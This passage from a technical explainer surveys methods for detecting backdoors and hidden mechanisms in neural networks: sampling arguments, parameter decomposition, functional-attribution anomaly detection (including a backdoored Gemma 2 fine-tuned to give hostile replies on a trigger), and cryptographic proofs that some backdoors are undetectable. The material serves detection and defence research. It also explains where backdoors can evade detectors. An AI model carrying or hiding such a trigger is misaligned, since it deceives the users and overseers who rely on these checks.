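By the same calculation, if a weight change leaves the outputs the same on all 10,000 random inputs tested, one can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than 0.03 per cent of inputs. For a model that answers a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 300,000 changed answers.

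This holds only for a direction chosen before the inputs are drawn. The 52,970 directions in the digit classifier were defined using a set of images, so they are guaranteed to pass on those images, and passing is no evidence about other images. Testing the directions properly requires new images.

It also helps to record the largest change on any input in the sample, because an average can hide a large change on a single input.

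Knowing where a rare behaviour is likely to occur reduces the number of inputs needed to find it. If it appears on 1 input in 100,000 overall, but only in computer code, and code makes up 1 per cent of the data, then it appears on 1 code input in 1,000. A sample of 3,000 code inputs would then contain about as many examples of it as 300,000 inputs of all kinds. A sample can also include inputs that the training data never contained, such as harmful requests or text with suspected triggers.

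The exact sample may matter little for explaining common behaviour. Matveev and colleagues found a similar pattern of recovery ranks when they used the test set instead of the training set as the probe set. But both sets came from the same distribution, and no sample from it, however large, will contain inputs it never produces.

### Judging inputs separately

A weight direction can affect the output on some inputs and not on others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue along a single weight direction. When an input calls for this fact, moving the weights along the direction changes the output. On other inputs, removing the direction entirely leaves the output unchanged. An average over all inputs doesn't show which inputs depend on the direction.

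One way to expose it is to measure degeneracy separately on different kinds of data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) do this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They choose a group of weights, such as one attention head, hold the rest fixed, and choose a data distribution, which need not be the training distribution. The refined coefficient is the learning coefficient λ with the volume measured over the chosen weights alone and the loss measured on the chosen data. With the behavioural loss, the weight w₂ in the two-weight network has a coefficient of 0 on the training data and ½ on any data where x₂ is sometimes 1.

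In theory, λ is ½ however rarely x₂ is 1, because λ describes the limit of zero tolerance, where any curvature above zero counts. In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate λ by sampling nearby weight settings and multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ, where n is the sample size and β is the inverse temperature. A penalty of strength γ keeps the samples close to the trained weights. For a single weight with average curvature c, this procedure gives

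½ · c / (c + γ/nβ).

Suppose that γ/nβ is 0.01 and that a weight has a curvature of 10 on 1 input in 100,000 and 0 on the rest. On the full data, the average curvature c is 0.0001 and the estimate is about 0.005, so the weight looks free to vary. On the relevant inputs alone, c is 10 and the estimate is almost exactly ½.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer with two induction heads. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. The two heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. The team therefore predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, predictions involving punctuation and special characters worsened most, as expected.

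The true coefficients of a transformer are unknown, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. The method also reveals a specialisation only if someone thinks to try the relevant kind of data.

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) try to find the specialised directions without specifying in advance which inputs belong together. They start from the idea that a network with many free directions on all its data should have even more on part of it. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition, looks for a set of directions where only a few matter for any one input.

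The gradient of the behavioural loss is zero on every input at the original weights, so it can't identify these directions. The team instead measure the distance between the output on an input x and the output on a randomly chosen input, and compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, this gradient has no component along a direction v if J(x)v = 0, meaning that v doesn't affect the output on x to first order. The method then learns a set of directions such that each gradient can be approximated by combining only a few of them.

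In a small network that compressed five input features into two hidden numbers, the method found five directions, each matching the weights for one feature. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching feature. The gradients rebuilt from these directions had a 19 per cent error, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. Because the method relies on gradients, it describes the effects of small weight changes and does not establish that a direction can be removed.

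### Removing what an input does not need

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced with the blue-sky example, tests removal more directly. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components:

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training the components involves three losses. One makes them add up to the original weights. Another makes the few components with the most influence on an input reproduce the network's output on that input by themselves. The third favours simple components, meaning those with low-rank matrices. Together the components still account for every weight, but the explanation of any one input can leave most of them out.

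The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. It required too much computation for real networks, because each component could be as large as the whole network, and it often needed careful tuning.

Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, works on a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text. Some were specialized. For example, two pieces helped to predict a closing angle bracket, and removing both lowered its probability in one example from 0.547 to 0.046. Removing a piece like this could barely change the average loss, but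 the method counts the piece as necessary on the inputs where it affects the prediction.

A second network estimates how necessary each component is at each position. The method checks these estimates by removing the unnecessary components wholly or partly, in many combinations. An artificial example from the paper shows why removing them all at once would be too weak a test. For each training text, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that text and call it necessary only there, then add one more component to make the sum come out right. Keeping only the necessary component would always reproduce the output, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Requiring the output to stay correct under every combination of removals rules out this decomposition, because components invented for other texts would interfere when only some of them were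 removed.

The language model passed this test only in part. Its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when unnecessary pieces were partly removed at random, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only pieces above a chosen level of necessity were kept. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some pieces labeled unnecessary are therefore essential as a group. The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit random interference that plays almost no part in normal operation, but they don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

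*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to larger language models, including Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Qwen3 with 8 billion. It uses between 24,576 and 36,864 components, of which 32 are active on average.

Judging each input separately preserves behaviour that is rare in the training data, but not behaviour that never occurs there. The 2026 decomposition of the small language model puts whatever its pieces fail to capture into a remainder, which the method defines as unnecessary on every input. Removing this remainder raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.01. If the model had a backdoor whose trigger was missing from that text, the weights behind it could end up in the remainder without affecting any of these measurements.

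### Raising an alarm

An explanation of a network's ordinary behaviour may be enough if there is a warning whenever the network uses a mechanism the explanation doesn't cover. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to provide that warning. It starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the network works normally, and flags any new input whose output seems to come from a different mechanism.

In the two-weight network, an explanation of the training data can leave out w₂. If w₂ is not zero, the explanation and the network give different outputs on the input (1, 1), and this difference can trigger an alarm. This check requires keeping the original network and running both versions, but not guessing the input in advance.

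Few large networks have an explanation complete enough to run this way. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore use the trusted inputs instead of an explanation. They make many small random changes to the weights while keeping the loss low on a separate set of clean inputs. For each changed network, they record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, treating the original network's answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags the new input if its losses correlate only weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

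Flat directions are central to why this works. To a first approximation, the random changes along a direction have a variance of

1/(βh + γ),

where h is the direction's curvature on trusted data, β controls how strongly the loss restricts the changes, and γ controls how close they stay to the original weights. The flatter the direction, the larger the changes. Suppose that βh is 99γ for w₁ and 0 for w₂. If the loss on a trusted input depends only on w₁, and the loss on a triggered input depends equally on both weights, their correlation is about 0.10. With equal variances it would be 0.71. The method thus gives the most influence to the very directions that one might otherwise discard.

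Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in directions that are flat on trusted data, since otherwise it would disturb normal behaviour. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, trained normally and then given a backdoor. They measured how the squared length of each input's gradient was spread over the directions, ordered from steepest to flattest. The steepest 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of it for clean inputs, compared with the steepest 1,605 for triggered inputs.

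The backdoor's gradients were therefore flatter by comparison, but 1,605 directions are only the steepest 13 per cent of the total. This result supports looking for anomalies among flatter directions, but it does not support the stronger claim that backdoors lie where the curvature is almost zero. Nobody has yet made the same measurement on a large model.

### How well the alarm works

The team tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They scored each defence by

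½ · (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1),

with either fall counted as zero if it is negative. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. When 5 per cent of the training images were poisoned, the best version that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Comparing all the test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.97.

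The language model test used a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to give a hostile reply when a trigger was present. The table shows the probability that each method ranked a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. The comparison methods look for unusual activations.

| Backdoor | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
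| User is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with activations trained to look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method also worked on a model trained to judge sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a false rule for one called Bob. When the trusted set contained only Alice's sums, a version of the method that compared all the inputs with one another perfectly separated Bob's sums from Alice's, even though both characters answer "True" or "False".

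Performance was much worse in some other tests. With 0.1 per cent of the images poisoned, the best version that judged inputs one at a time scored 0.63, slightly above the best existing defence at 0.59. Part of this drop may reflect how the defences were scored, because an attack that seldom works leaves little for a defence to prevent. On one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, two of the three such versions scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, while an existing defence scored 0.999. The method was also worse than simpler methods at recognising images slightly different from the training data.

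The trusted set has to be clean. When 5 per cent of it contained the same trigger as the test inputs, the probability of ranking a triggered image above a clean one fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for the most affected version. The set also has to be broad enough to include rare legitimate behaviours. The language experiments used 313 trusted examples, and a sample of that size has a 73 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 inputs. A missed behaviour that has its own mechanism could look as anomalous as a backdoor.

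False alarms may be the larger practical problem. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold so that it flags 5 per cent of trusted inputs. If 1 input in 100,000 contains a backdoor trigger, this produces about 5,000 false alarms for each real one. The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-weight model and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, while the activation methods take about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. The team suggest running a faster method first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

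### What cryptography rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect without a secret key. This holds for any classifier if the examiner can only query it, and for certain simple kinds even if the examiner has all the weights and training data.

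A wider probe set doesn't protect against such an attacker. In the version where the examiner can only query the classifier, they can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Agreement on a probe set therefore can't prove that a network has no backdoor. Removing a proven symmetry is still safe because the proof covers every input, including the trigger, but doing so doesn't remove the backdoor.

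The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. Its strongest version covers networks built on random features, not language models, and an ordinary backdoor learned from poisoned data may be much easier to find. The theorem also assumes that the examiner must judge the network before seeing the trigger, so it does not rule out detecting the trigger when someone uses it.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility as a game. An attacker chooses a function with yes-or-no answers and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces the function with one that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered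 function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can relearn the function from a small random sample, which probably contains no altered answers. The defender then uses the relearned function to predict the answer on the input in question and compares it with the actual answer, repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote. This works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given kind can produce every combination of answers. Altered answers must therefore be rarer for richer kinds of function, which have a larger d.

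These guarantees require the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one, and defence would be impossible. Real attackers usually do choose their triggers, so the guarantees don't directly apply to them.

With realistic computing power, the defender can still succeed for any kind of function that an efficient algorithm can learn, and for some others. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute. Neural networks can compute the same functions, so no efficient defence can protect every network an attacker might construct. The proof relies on scrambled circuits, so it doesn't settle whether a defence could work for the networks that ordinary training produces.
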